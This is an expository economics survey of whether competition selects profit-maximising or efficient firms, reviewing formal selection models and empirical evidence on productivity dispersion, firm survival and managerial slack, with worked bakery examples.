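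## What formal models show about whether profit maximisers survive

How quickly a better firm outgrows a worse one depends on how much more it earns and how much of its profit it reinvests. Suppose two bakeries of equal size grow only by reinvesting their own profits. One earns 10 per cent a year on its capital, the most that any bakery could, and the other earns 8 per cent. If both reinvest all their profits, the ratio of their capital after t years is (1.10/1.08)^t. After ten years, the upper end of Williamson's range, the better bakery has only 55 per cent of their combined capital. It needs about 120 years to reach 90 per cent.

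Now suppose that the owner of the better bakery spends half of her profit instead of reinvesting it. Her bakery grows by 5 per cent a year while its rival grows by 8 per cent, so after 78 years the rival has 90 per cent of the capital, even though her bakery is still more profitable.

Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, explain that Nelson and Winter obtained a result supporting Friedman by assuming that prices are fixed and all firms have the same technology. Under these assumptions, one kind of firm is the fittest in all circumstances, and reinvestment makes it dominant. Later models that relax these assumptions provide mixed support for Friedman.

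### Patient owners

In their 2002 model, Blume and Easley let owners choose how much to save. Each owner has one firm, cannot borrow or invest elsewhere, and buys this year's inputs with money kept from last year's sales. In the version they use for their examples, an owner reinvests a constant fraction β of her revenue. β is her discount factor, the weight she gives to next year's consumption relative to this year's. If each pound spent on inputs brings in R pounds of revenue, then

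growth factor of the firm's capital = β × R.

An owner with a β of 0.90 and an R of 1.10 has a growth factor of 0.99, so her firm shrinks by 1 per cent a year. A less efficient firm with an R of 1.08 grows by 2.6 per cent a year if its owner has a β of 0.95. The less efficient firm eventually dominates, even if the impatient owner maximises profit and her rival does not.

If the two owners are equally patient, the model supports Friedman. A profit maximiser drives out any rival, even one in a different industry, that never earns a higher return and repeatedly earns a return that is lower by at least some fixed percentage. The exception is a rival that alone makes a product consumers badly want, because the product's price would rise without limit as the rival's output shrank.

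Economists have no obvious reason to expect the best-run firms to have the most patient owners. A family that wants to pass on its firm may run it badly but reinvest for decades, and the shareholders of a well-run company may insist on dividends.

### Firms that choose at random

The result most favourable to Friedman comes from a model in which firms do not try to make a profit. Luo (1995), in *Evolution and Market Competition*, assumed that firms enter an industry without any motive, choose their outputs at random, and leave when their wealth becomes negative. She proved that the industry converges to perfect competition as firms become tiny relative to the market and the cost of entry becomes small, so that the surviving firms produce what a profit maximiser would produce.

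As in Enke's argument, a falling price removes all but the lowest-cost firms. Suppose each new bakery picks a daily output and never changes it. A loaf costs £1.02 on average in a bakery that makes 80 a day, £1.00 in one that makes 100 and £1.03 in one that makes 120. Once new bakeries have lowered the price to £1.00, only those that happened to choose 100 loaves can survive.

Savings can delay this for a long time. An 80-loaf bakery that saved £10,000 when bread was expensive loses £1.60 a day at a price of £1.00 a loaf. If it opens 300 days a year, its savings will last about 21 years.

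Luo (2009), in *Natural Selection, Irrationality and Monopolistic Competition*, extended the argument to firms that sell slightly different products and have different costs and customers. In this version, the survivors combine the right output with the best technology and the most favourable demand. A firm with poor technology disappears even if it chooses the best output for that technology. The survivors behave as though they maximised profit, but they produce less than the output that would minimise their average cost.

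Luo's models meet Alchian's main requirement by assumption. In each period there is some chance, however small, that a firm will enter with nearly the best technology and output, so eventually one does. The models also assume that firms keep the output they started with, and that demand and technology stay the same for as long as selection takes. They therefore show that competition can select efficient firms even if nobody seeks profit, given enough variety and time.

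### Getting ahead by earning less

Because Luo's firms are tiny, no firm can hurt another by changing its own output. Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, showed that Friedman's claim can fail when firms are large enough to affect the price. A firm may then take an action that lowers its own profit but lowers its rivals' profits by more. Schaffer called such behaviour "spiteful", whatever the firm's motive.

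Suppose two firms bottle the same mineral water at no cost, and the price is 12 minus their total output. If each produces 4, the price is 4 and each earns 16. Neither could earn more by changing only its own output. If one of them switches to 6, the price falls to 2. The firm that switched then earns 12, which is 4 less than before, and its rival earns 8, which is 8 less.

The rival can maximise its profit given the other firm's output of 6 by cutting its own output to 3, which raises the price to 3. The rival then earns 9, and the firm that refuses to maximise earns 18. That firm could earn 20.25 by cutting its output to 4.5, but it already earns twice as much as the maximiser. A defender of Friedman could say that a far-sighted maximiser would have committed itself to 6 from the start, since 18 is more than 16. This is a fair reply if the rival backs down, but if the rival doesn't, the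 firm has lost money.

Whether earning more than a rival helps a firm survive depends on how much it must earn to stay open. If each firm must earn 13 to pay its debts, both fail at outputs of 6 and 4. If each must earn 10, only the firm producing 4 closes. The other can then sell its 6 units at a price of 6 and earn 36, the most a monopolist could make in this market. Selection has favoured the spiteful firm, and customers pay more than they did when there were two firms.

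Copying can have a similar effect without any firm closing. In *The evolution of walrasian behavior*, a working paper that *Econometrica* published in 1997, Vega Redondo (1996) studied a fixed number of firms that usually copy successful rivals and occasionally experiment. In the long run they all choose the competitive output, the one that would maximise profit if a firm's output had no effect on the price. With two water firms, each produces 6, which brings the price down to their cost of zero.

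The algebra is short. If the firms produce a and b, the first firm's lead over the second is

(12 − a − b)(a − b).

Against a rival that produces 4, this lead is largest when a is 6. Once both produce 6, a firm that moves to any other output a falls behind by (a − 6)². For example, if it goes back to 4, it earns 8 and its rival earns 12. The firm sees that its rival did better and returns to 6, where both earn nothing. They could earn 16 each if they both produced 4, but neither discovers this by copying whoever is ahead.

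This result shows that whether firms maximise profit and whether the outcome is efficient are separate questions, though Friedman's readers often combine them. The firms do not maximise profit, since each ignores its own effect on the price, yet the outcome is more efficient than the one maximisers would reach. Maximisers would each produce 4, and their profits and the consumers' gains would total 64. These firms each produce 6 and earn nothing, but the total rises to 72, all of which goes to consumers.

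Copying does not always help society, though. Schipper (2001), in *Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, extended Vega Redondo's result to other situations, including the use of common resources. Suppose that two villages fish the same lake, and that each boat brings in 12 minus the total number of boats, after its running costs. The arithmetic is the same as for the water firms. If each village maximises its own income, it sends 4 boats and earns 16, but if the villages copy whoever is ahead, each ends up sending 6 boats and earning nothing. The fish are worth the same to buyers elsewhere however many boats go out, so nobody gains from the extra boats.

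The result about copying is also fragile. Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2010), in *Imitation and the evolution of Walrasian behavior*, proved that it fails if firms' costs differ even slightly. Suppose that one water firm has no costs, the other has a cost of 0.1 per unit, and both produce 6. If the first firm cuts its output to 5.9, the price rises to 0.1, so it earns 0.59 while its rival just breaks even. The rival then copies the cut because the first firm earns more. Many small steps like this can take both firms far from the competitive output. In the paper's experiments with people, however, the competitive output still predicted the results well. So we should not dismiss Vega Redondo's conclusion just because the proof needs identical costs, though experiments can't show that real companies behave this way.

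### Dividends and bankruptcy

In the examples so far, a firm knows what its output will earn. In *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, Dutta and Radner (1999) asked what happens when earnings are random and a firm closes as soon as its capital runs out. They found that a firm that maximises profit is certain to fail eventually, while some firms that do not may last forever.

In this model, profit is the expected value of everything the firm will ever pay out, discounted at the market rate of interest. Using total earnings instead would be odd. A firm that maximised them would never pay a dividend, because paying one brings bankruptcy closer, so its investors would receive nothing.

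A pound kept in the firm is useful mainly as insurance against a run of losses. The first £10,000 in the bank may save a bakery from closing next month, but the fortieth £10,000 makes very little difference. At some level of capital, which Dutta and Radner called b*, keeping another pound in the firm is worth exactly £1 to the owners. They should pay out nothing while capital is below b*, and any capital above that level.

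This policy puts a ceiling on the firm's reserves. Each time the firm reaches the ceiling, there is some chance that a run of losses will use up all its capital before it gets back there. Even if that chance is small, it never shrinks, so the firm eventually fails. A firm that lets its reserves grow becomes safer over time. If its risk of failure is 2 per cent in the first year and halves every year, the chance that it ever fails is less than 4 per cent.

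For a simple alternative to profit maximisation, Dutta and Radner considered a firm that pays out a fixed amount w each year. If its earnings have a mean of m and a variance of s per year, and it starts with capital y, then

P(surviving forever) = 1 − exp[−2(m − w)y/s], if w is less than m.

Suppose a bakery starts with £100,000 and earns £50,000 a year on average, with a standard deviation of £50,000. If it pays out £40,000 a year, it has a 55 per cent chance of surviving forever. Paying out £30,000 raises the chance to 80 per cent, and paying out £50,000 or more reduces it to zero.

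One can also work out how long the maximiser lasts. Let V(y) be the value of the bakery to its owners when it has capital y, and r the rate of interest. Below the ceiling, V satisfies

rV = mV′ + (s/2)V″, with V(0) = 0, V′(b*) = 1 and V″(b*) = 0.

V′ is what another pound of capital is worth to the owners, and V″ is how fast that value changes as capital grows. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, the solution is a ceiling of about £178,000. The bakery lasts about 610 years on average if it starts with £100,000.

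So although the maximiser is certain to fail eventually, it may not do so for a very long time. It has roughly a 10 per cent chance of failing in its first 50 years, while the bakery that pays out £40,000 every year has a 44 per cent chance, because it keeps paying even when it is nearly out of money. The maximiser remains more likely to survive than that bakery for about 350 years. Riskier businesses fail sooner, and with a standard deviation of £100,000 the maximiser lasts about 80 years on average. An owner can always make her firm safer than the maximiser by keeping a little more in reserve. With a ceiling of £250,000, the first bakery would last more than 10,000 years on average.

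Dutta and Radner also let the entrepreneur choose among projects with different risks. Near bankruptcy, a profit maximiser behaves almost as if only survival mattered and picks the project with the highest ratio of mean to variance. At the ceiling, they pick the project with the highest mean, however risky.

The argument assumes that an extra pound of capital raises the firm's expected earnings by less than the rate of interest. If the firm could invest its reserves at the full market rate, its owners would lose nothing by leaving the money in the firm, and would have no reason to set a ceiling on them. Dutta and Radner therefore restricted the firm's ability to invest in the capital market. This restriction is reasonable if managers with too much cash tend to waste it, as Jensen came to believe, but less so if shareholders can trust them to buy government bonds.

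Whether investors can refuse money to founders who do not maximise profit depends on how scarce good projects are. Suppose the best bakery could return £1.30 in expected value for each pound invested, and investors can get only £1.10 elsewhere. Its founder needs to offer them only £1.10, so she can take the other 20p herself or leave it in the firm to make it safer. Founders have to maximise profit only if their projects could return barely enough to attract funding.

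The founder would lose this freedom if anybody could copy the best bakery immediately and without limit. Investors could then demand the full £1.30, and would fund only maximisers. Each bakery would still fail eventually, but other maximisers would replace it, so Friedman's description of the industry would be correct at all times. Dutta and Radner argue that if copying takes even a short time, some founders can raise money without maximising.

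Otherwise, new firms do not change the long-run result. Suppose that every year ten maximising bakeries open, along with one non-maximising bakery that will last forever. If the maximisers last 610 years on average, their number settles at around 6,100. The immortal bakeries outnumber them only after more than 6,000 years. The theorem refutes the claim that maximisers must make up most of the survivors in the very long run, but it is weak evidence about firms in a century-old industry.

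A firm's owners can also do well even if the firm fails. A maximising bakery that fails after paying dividends for 80 years may have made its shareholders richer than a cautious one that is still open. Friedman wrote that successful firms acquire resources to expand, but here the most successful firms pay those resources out to shareholders. To predict how common maximising firms will be, an economist would have to know where the shareholders invest their dividends.

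Random returns can favour caution even if no firm goes bankrupt. A bakery that is equally likely each year to increase its capital by 60 per cent or lose 50 per cent has an average return of 5 per cent. But one good year and one bad year multiply its capital by 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8, so after ten of each it has about 11 per cent of what it started with. A bakery that always grows by 2 per cent has 149 per cent after the same 20 years. Maximising the expected growth rate of wealth is known to gamblers as the Kelly rule, and Blume and Easley report that it also does well in competition among investors. They have conjectured that selection among firms similarly favours those with the highest expected logarithm of revenue, which gives more weight to large losses than the ordinary average does.

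### When success changes prices

Blume and Easley showed that an economy can be inefficient even when earnings are certain, all owners are equally patient and every firm maximises profit. This is because a successful firm's growth changes the prices that made it successful.

In their first example, two firms use labour to make two goods, which we can call cups and saucers. The cup maker produces 1 cup and 0.1 saucers from each unit of labour, and the saucer maker produces 1 saucer and 0.001 cups. Each firm spends a constant fraction of this year's revenue on next year's labour. If the cup maker has a good year, it hires more workers and produces more cups. The price of cups then falls, so the firm makes a loss and has to shrink. Cups become scarce and their price rises again.

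These swings die out if consumers are fairly willing to replace cups with saucers. Economists measure this willingness by the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which consumers change the ratio of cups to saucers when the relative price changes by 1 per cent. In the example, the swings continue forever if the elasticity is below about 0.4. At an elasticity of one third, the cup maker's share of all spending on labour alternates between about 36 and 79 per cent, while an efficient economy would keep it at about 54 per cent. At still lower elasticities, the shares move chaotically and never repeat.

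Neither firm wastes labour, but together they produce the wrong mix of goods. An outsider with perfect foresight would lend to the cup maker before the good years and withdraw the money before the bad ones. The model has no such lending, so each firm invests most just before its product becomes cheap.

With more firms, the swings can even reward inefficient production. Blume and Easley's second example has four firms, which produce the following from one unit of labour:

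| Firm | Cups | Saucers |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.05 | 1 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.15 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.7 |

C and D are inefficient. If A and B shared one unit of labour in the right proportions, they could make the same 0.3 cups as D, but 0.76 saucers instead of D's 0.7. They could also make as many cups as C and more saucers. Yet C and D are the only survivors if the elasticity of substitution is below about 0.12.

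This happens because growth compounds. Suppose prices swing so far that saucers fetch nearly all the money in one period and cups fetch nearly all of it in the next. When saucers are expensive, C earns 1.5 times as much as A per unit of labour, because it makes 0.15 saucers instead of 0.1. When cups are expensive, it earns 0.9 times as much as A. Over the two periods, the growth factor of C's capital is therefore 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35 times A's. D gains on B in the same way. A and B would do better at steady prices, but they are too specialised to survive the swings.

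Blume and Easley simulated an economy with only C and D, and then let an entrepreneur discover A's method. The new method would make the economy more productive, but the entrepreneur lost her money even when she started with a third of all the capital. If A and B merged and divided their capital sensibly, however, they would drive out C and D. Selection fails here because A's and B's methods are efficient only in combination, and nobody coordinates them.

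These examples work only if consumers want the two goods in nearly fixed proportions and firms cannot store output or borrow to get through a bad year. They show that selection need not lead to efficiency, as Koopmans suspected, but they don't show that such cycles are common. *How Darwinian Should an Economy Be?* describes a related trade-off. Stronger selection helps an economy follow changing conditions, but it can worsen price swings. It also removes firms that do badly now but might do well later, so the economy takes longer to adapt when conditions change.

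### Investors who pick the wrong firms

Friedman's argument might work better if investors moved money to the most profitable firms. In Blume and Easley's model, when all investors foresee prices correctly, nobody funds an inefficient firm, so the economy is efficient from the beginning. This efficiency doesn't result from selection, because there are never any inefficient firms to eliminate.

If some investors are wrong about which firms are profitable, what happens to the firms depends on what happens to the investors. Blume and Easley added an inefficient method to the cups and saucers economy, one that produces only 80 per cent as much as the saucer maker. One investor always puts an eighth of his money into this method and the rest into the cup maker. The other expects the prices that would occur if everybody were rational. These expectations are wrong while the first investor still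 has money, so the second may put too much into the saucer maker.

In their example, the economy reaches the efficient outcome only if the second investor starts with more than about 99.94 per cent of the wealth. Otherwise the first investor never goes broke, so he keeps funding the inefficient method indefinitely. His funding is the outside money that Friedman mentioned in his proviso.

Blume and Easley chose the second investor's rule for dividing money between cups and saucers to produce this result, and they note that other rules lead to the efficient outcome from any starting point. A rational investor who could predict prices correctly in all circumstances would also do better, and in another of their examples he gradually acquires all the wealth of an investor who funds only firms that do not maximise profit. But he would have to know what mistakes everybody else would make, which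 Blume and Easley think is too much to assume. They conclude that the argument from capital markets is "even less successful" than the argument from retained earnings.

The results for investors are more balanced. In their survey, Blume and Easley explain that markets select investors with correct beliefs if people are equally patient and can trade claims on every possible future event. For instance, someone who is sure that it will never rain will sell all her claims to money on rainy days and have nothing when it rains. In this case, investors' attitudes to risk don't affect who survives. But real markets do not offer claims on every event, so optimists may win. If they bid up share prices, rational investors may decide to save less, and the rational investors' share of wealth then declines.

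### When Friedman's claim holds

For the surviving firms to behave as though they maximised profit, it is enough that:

- some firms already behave that way, and continue to do so;
- no firm is large enough to gain by hurting its rivals;
- the owners of the maximising firms reinvest at least as large a share of their revenue as other owners do;
- earnings are steady enough, or reserves large enough, that bad luck rarely closes a maximising firm;
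- firms that fall short cannot keep raising money from outside.

Predicting prices and output from the textbook model also requires prices to settle down as firms grow and shrink. Otherwise the economy may stay far from the predicted equilibrium even if every firm maximises profit.

Some of these conditions are hard to satisfy together. Small firms can't manipulate prices, but they may go bankrupt after one bad year. Heavy reinvestment speeds up selection, but it can cause the swings that keep prices from settling. The conditions fit a city with two hundred bakeries much better than the market for large passenger jets, where two manufacturers make most of the planes and governments have often helped to pay for new models. Even among bakeries, the conditions have to last. They may need to hold for a few years if the less efficient bakeries make losses, but for much longer if those bakeries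 only grow more slowly.

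## Evidence on whether less productive firms lose out, and how fast

In the formal models, a less efficient firm can last for a century. Whether such firms last that long in real industries depends on how much less efficient they are than their rivals, how often they close and how quickly the better firms expand. Economists now have records of individual factories, so they can measure a factory's efficiency and then check whether it survives. An older method is to infer efficiency from survival without measuring it separately.

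### The survivor technique

In *The Economies of Scale*, George Stigler (1958) proposed finding which size of firm has the lowest costs by looking at which sizes gain market share. He reasoned that competition between firms of different sizes "sifts out the more efficient enterprises" (quoted in *Diseconomies of Scale*). Researchers could also interview engineers or study company accounts, but interviews take a long time and accounts can be misleading.

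The researcher sorts an industry's firms into size classes and divides each class's later market share by its earlier one. Suppose that over ten years small bakeries' share of bread sales falls from 40 to 30 per cent, medium-sized bakeries' share rises from 35 to 45 per cent, and large bakeries' share stays at 25 per cent. The ratios are 0.75, 1.29 and 1, so medium-sized bakeries rank as the most efficient under this technique and small ones as the least.

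Norton and Norton (1986), in *Economies of Scale and the New Technology of Daily Newspapers*, applied the technique to a change that should have helped smaller firms. A worker on an old typesetting machine set three to five lines a minute, while the computer systems that replaced it could handle several thousand. This made the first copy of a newspaper cheaper to produce, which matters most to a paper with few copies to spread the cost over. Between 1964 and 1981, American dailies selling 10,000 to 100,000 copies gained market share, and those selling 250,000 to 500,000 lost it. Both changes were larger than chance would easily explain.

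Newspapers selling under 5,000 copies lost share, and those selling more than 500,000 gained some. Norton and Norton could not tell whether the largest papers gained because they had lower distribution costs, had absorbed failing rivals or were picking up readers from declining papers. They also found that size was a poor predictor of which papers closed, and that new papers did not explain the smaller papers' gains. Much of the shift must therefore have come from existing papers growing or shrinking. A paper that shrank from 260,000 copies to 90,000 would have added to the successful class's share by moving into it.

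A size class can also gain share for reasons unrelated to how efficiently its firms produce. *Optimum Plant Size in United Kingdom Industries* (1973) gives this as the main criticism of the technique. For example, if a new law exempted bakeries with fewer than 50 staff from an expensive inspection, small bakeries would gain customers without becoming more efficient at baking.

A size class can also gain share by chance. Giordano (2003), in *Using the Survivor Technique to Estimate Returns to Scale*, distinguishes the technique from research on Gibrat's law, under which a firm's growth rate does not depend on its size. If growth were random in this way, some size classes would still gain share over any given decade, just as some of Borel's coin-tossers stay ahead for years. This is a serious problem for the technique if firms of many sizes have the same costs, and Peltzman (1977) describes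 constant costs over a wide range of output as a common finding.

In 1967 the economist William Shepherd questioned what the technique shows about economies of scale. Norton and Norton cite him and Stigler for the point that it measures private costs but not social ones. A newspaper with no local rival can raise its advertising rates and use the profit to grow, and the technique will count this growth as efficiency. It would also rank the dirty paper mill above the clean one. Because it only ranks size classes, it doesn't show whether the losing firms' costs were 1 per cent or 50 per cent higher.

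Researchers can sometimes check the result against an independent estimate. Rogers, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, applied the technique to large integrated steel mills. His results were consistent with an earlier engineering study, which had put the smallest efficient mill at 6 million tons a year. This is good evidence that survival tracked production costs in that industry. Atack, however, argues that the technique gives only descriptive estimates of the best size, even when its assumptions hold.

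One of those assumptions is that competition favours firms with low costs, so we can't use the technique to measure how strongly competition favours them. For that, we need a measure of efficiency that doesn't depend on which firms survived.

### Twice the output from the same inputs

The usual measure is total factor productivity, which compares a factory's output with all its measured inputs together:

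TFP = Y / (Kᵃ Lᵇ Mᶜ).

Y is output, K is capital, L is labour and M is materials. The exponents weight each input by how much output rises when the factory uses more of it. If two bakeries have the same ovens, staff and flour, and one bakes 120 loaves while the other bakes 100, the first has 1.2 times the TFP of the second.

Syverson (2010), in *What Determines Productivity?*, compares the total factor productivity of American factories within narrow industries, an example of which is saw-blade manufacturing (Syverson 2012, *The Sources and Consequences of Productivity Differences*). On average, a factory at the 90th percentile of productivity in its industry makes 1.92 times as much from the same measured inputs as one at the 10th percentile. In an industry whose gap is one standard deviation wider than average, the ratio is about 2.3. Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow (2009) found that the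 average ratio was above 5 in China and India.

These gaps are hard to reconcile with the claim that only firms close to the best survive. If the two American factories paid the same prices for their inputs, the weaker one's costs per unit would be 92 per cent higher. Enke's argument implies that the price should fall until such a factory closes. The weaker factory was still open at the time of the census, although it may have closed the year after.

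Part of the gap comes from poor measurement. Syverson calls TFP a "measure of our ignorance", because it includes every difference in output that the recorded inputs don't explain. A bakery with experienced bakers will look more productive than one with trainees if the records show only how many people each employs. Fox and Smeets (2011), in *Does Input Quality Drive Measured Differences in Firm Productivity?*, tested this explanation in eight Danish industries. After they accounted for workers' schooling, experience and pay, the ratio fell from 3.27 to 2.68. On a logarithmic scale, that removes about a sixth of the gap, so differences among workers leave most of it unexplained.

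The direction of selection is much less doubtful. According to Syverson, researchers have found in almost every country, period and industry they studied that more productive firms are more likely to survive. Large productivity gaps can still persist. Suppose that 6 per cent of good bakeries and 10 per cent of bad ones close each year, and that half of the new bakeries that replace them are good and half are bad. Good bakeries last longer, so their share of the industry rises, but it never gets above 62.5 per cent, even though bad bakeries continue to close at the higher rate.

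So a wide productivity gap between firms is compatible with selection, but it means that an economist can't assume a randomly chosen survivor is close to the best. This is a problem for Friedman's claim about individual firms, but much less of one for Alchian, who expected survivors only to make a profit.

### How long an advantage lasts

Selection also depends on productive firms staying productive. Syverson reports that a factory with above-average productivity keeps, on average, 60 to 80 per cent of its lead (measured in logarithms) the following year. At 70 per cent, a bakery that is 20 per cent more productive than average would be about 14 per cent ahead after one year and, if its lead kept shrinking at the same rate, only 3 per cent ahead after five.

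That would leave selection little time. The bakery that needed about 120 years to dominate its slightly less profitable rival had to keep its advantage throughout. If the two bakeries grew only by reinvesting their profits, an advantage that nearly disappeared after five years would hardly change their market shares.

But the same figures fit another explanation. Suppose that 70 per cent of the variation in productivity comes from lasting differences between bakeries and 30 per cent from luck that changes every year. We would again expect an above-average bakery to keep 70 per cent of its lead next year, because some of this year's lead was luck, but now we would expect it to still have that 70 per cent ten years later. Errors in the data would look like yearly luck too. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to follow the same factories for many years.

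### Efficient bakeries and popular ones

Most factory records give the value of sales, not the number of goods sold, so researchers usually calculate productivity from revenue, adjusted for the industry's average price. A firm can therefore look productive either because it makes more from its inputs or because it charges higher prices. Suppose two bakeries each spend £100 on inputs. One bakes 120 loaves and sells them at 90p each, earning £108. The other bakes only 90 loaves but charges £1.30 each because it is the only bakery on its side of town, earning £117. Measured by revenue, the second bakery is 8 per cent more productive, even though it bakes fewer loaves for the same spending.

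Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, studied industries where they could observe each producer's prices and quantities separately. This let them distinguish physical productivity, the quantity of goods from given inputs, from revenue productivity. For each producer,

revenue productivity = physical productivity × price relative to the industry average.

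They found that producers with high physical productivity tend to charge low prices, while those with high revenue productivity tend to charge high ones. In the example, the first bakery passes part of its cost advantage on to customers, and the second can charge more because it has no competitors nearby.

Foster and colleagues concluded that efficiency and demand each affect survival, and that earlier research had understated both effects by combining them. Suppose a bakery learns to make 10 per cent more bread from the same inputs and cuts its price by 5 per cent. Its revenue rises by only 4.5 per cent, so a researcher who looks only at revenue will miss more than half of the improvement. The ratio of 1.92 is also based on revenue, so it probably understates how much factories differ in physical efficiency.

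They also found that young producers charge less than established ones, so revenue figures make newcomers look less efficient than they are and understate how much they add to an industry's productivity. This matters for the sociologists' argument that organisations rarely change and that better forms spread mainly through the founding of new ones.

So competition selects for profitability, and efficiency is only one source of profit. This is consistent with Friedman's claim, which was about returns. It is harder to reconcile with Fama and Jensen's assumption that the survivor delivers what customers want at the lowest price. The bakery charging £1.30 survives because it has no rival nearby. If one opened and forced its price down to 90p, the bakery would take in £81 and lose £19. Treating bread sold around the corner as a different product could save the assumption, but only by making every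 monopolist the cheapest supplier in its own market.

Evidence from Colombia suggests that selection becomes stricter when competition increases. In *Trade Reforms and Market Selection*, Eslava, Haltiwanger and colleagues divided factories' profit margins into productivity, demand, mark-ups and the cost of inputs, and found that all four helped to explain which factories closed. Using a trade reform that changed tariffs by different amounts in different sectors, they also found that greater foreign competition made closure depend more strongly on all four. Enke's argument required strong competition, and in Colombia the strength of competition did affect which factories survived.

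### Closing the worst or improving them

An industry can become more productive because its weak firms close or because they improve. Suppose 100 bakeries have one baker each, and 50 bakers make 100 loaves a day while the other 50 make 60, so the average is 80. If 20 of the weaker bakeries close, the average rises to 85. It also rises to 85 if none closes and the weaker bakers each learn to make 70.

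The formula for Alchian's wage example assumed that surviving firms never change. Without that assumption, it needs another term:

change in the average of z = Cov(z, w) / (average of w) + (average of w × Δz) / (average of w).

Here z is the number of loaves per baker, w is again the factor by which a firm grows, and Δz is the change in a surviving bakery's z. The covariance term measures selection, and the term with Δz measures improvement within firms. All 5 loaves come from selection if the weak bakeries close, and from improvement within firms if they learn.

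In 2005, the American economist James Schmitz published a study of iron mines around the Great Lakes that became more productive after facing foreign competition. For nearly a century, the mines had sold ore to nearby steelmakers without such competition. In the early 1980s, Brazilian producers offered to deliver ore to Chicago for substantially less than the local price. Output per worker in the American and Canadian mines had changed little over the previous decade, but it doubled within a few years, and output per unit of materials rose by more than half. Schmitz attributed most of these gains to changes in working practices, such as employing fewer surplus workers and keeping machines running more of the time.

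The mines had therefore survived for decades with about twice the labour they turned out to need. They could do so because their rivals were equally wasteful, as Jensen and Meckling's reasoning about shared waste implies. The case also supports Lester's inference that if a firm can become more efficient when its relative costs rise, it was forgoing profit before.

That inference may not be justified for the mines. Managers might have known about the surplus workers for years but expected a strike if they tried to remove them. Once the mines were likely to close, the workers had more reason to accept new practices. If so, the managers could have been maximising profit all along, given what the workers would agree to, even though the mines were inefficient.

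Matthew Backus studied American ready-mixed concrete plants in *Why Is Productivity Correlated with Competition?* (2020). Wet concrete sets within hours, so plants compete only with others nearby, and a researcher can compare many local markets for the same product instead of relying on a single case. Plants in more competitive markets are more productive on average, and Backus tested whether this is because competition closes weak plants or because it makes plants better.

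He first checked whether the more productive plants had a larger share of sales in competitive markets than elsewhere, and found no sign that they did. He then modelled each plant's decision to close, to correct for observing only the plants that stayed open. Finally, he compared the whole range of productivity across markets. If competition worked by closing the worst plants, competitive markets should have fewer very unproductive plants, but their best plants should be much like the best elsewhere. None of his tests found stronger selection in the more competitive markets, and all of them suggested that competition raised plants' productivity directly. He mentioned specialisation and better management as possible reasons.

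Inefficient concrete plants may still close, but extra closures don't explain why plants in competitive markets do better. The possibility of closure can still matter, since managers may improve a plant because they are afraid of losing it. In the iron mines, the threat of closure seems to have brought about improvements that had not been made in a century of operation.

Whether competition closes firms or only threatens them matters for the selection argument, because a threat works only on people who notice it and know how to respond. Machlup's driver, who looks at the traffic and adjusts, describes this process better than Alchian's travellers, who never change roads. Friedman may still be right that firms facing competition will have lower costs, but managers who cut costs because they are worried don't support his claim that it doesn't matter why firms behave as they do.

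### Do the better firms grow?

Selection can also work through the growth of good firms, as it apparently did among newspapers. Giovanni Dosi and colleagues looked for this among manufacturing firms in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States in *Productivity, Market Selection, and Corporate Growth* (2015). They found that a firm's productivity relative to its rivals only weakly predicted how fast it would grow. Changes in its own productivity predicted growth better, but most of the variation in growth came from other characteristics of the firms.

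The models in which profitable firms reinvest and take over their industry need a much closer link between productivity and growth than this. A productive firm may stay small because its owner doesn't want to manage more people, because banks won't lend to her or because she already reaches everyone who wants her product. She may also prefer to keep her output low and her price high. In that case her firm does well, but less productive firms lose few customers to it.

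The link also seems to have weakened in the United States. Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2020), in *Changing Business Dynamism and Productivity*, asked why American jobs now move between businesses less than in earlier decades. They found that the changes in productivity that businesses experienced had become more varied, which on its own should have led more jobs to move, but that a given rise in productivity led to less hiring than before. This weaker response explained a significant part of the decline in job movement, and there were signs that it had slowed national productivity growth.

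Weaker hiring does not necessarily mean that inefficient firms are safer from closure, because a firm can expand its sales by buying machines instead of hiring people. Still, the result gives reason not to assume that the speed of selection is constant. The American ratio of 1.92 comes from factory data for 1977, and both that gap and the rate at which better factories gained on worse ones may have changed since.

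Another way to measure the speed is to follow industries after many new firms enter. In 2021 Lucia Foster and several co-authors did this for the US private sector, looking at industries where an unusually large number of firms had entered over three years. In the next three years, firms' output per job becomes more unequal and the industry's productivity grows more slowly. In the three years after that, the gap narrows and growth picks up. The pattern is stronger in high-technology industries. It looks like Alchian's shotgun process, in which many firms try different things and the failures become apparent later. The sequence takes about nine years, near the upper end of the five to ten years that Williamson allowed. However, the gap could narrow because the weak firms close or because they learn from the strong ones.

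## Evidence on whether competition removes badly governed organisations

A factory can be unproductive because its machines are old or because its managers waste money. Fama and Jensen hold that surviving organisations keep agency costs low, so their argument depends on competition penalising waste by managers. Even in theory, it is unclear whether competition does this, because it changes both what managers gain from effort and what owners gain from demanding it.

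### Cheap flour and idle managers

Oliver Hart's *The Market Mechanism as an Incentive Scheme* (1983) models an industry in which owners run some firms and hired managers run the rest. Shareholders in the manager-run firms can see profits but not costs or effort. Suppose the shareholders of one such firm, a bakery, expect a profit of £100 a day. The manager sells 1,000 loaves a day at £1 each, and each costs at least 90p to make, so she can't waste anything. If cheaper flour cuts the minimum cost to 80p, she can waste £100 a day without the shareholders noticing. But owner-run bakeries will respond to the cheaper flour by baking more bread, which lowers the price. If the price falls to 92p, she can waste only £20 a day.

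Competition stops a manager from wasting a saving only when costs fall for the whole industry. If a bakery's manager found a cheap supplier that nobody else used, bread would still sell for £1 and she could waste the whole saving. Competition would also do little if hired managers ran every bakery, since they could all waste the saving instead of expanding.

Hart assumed that managers want a certain income and don't value anything above it, so bonuses can't motivate them. David Scharfstein (1988), in *Product-Market Competition and Managerial Slack*, showed that competition can increase the waste if managers always value extra money. Shareholders can then pay managers to work harder, but they have less reason to do so when competition lowers the price in good times, because a hard-working manager's output is then worth less.

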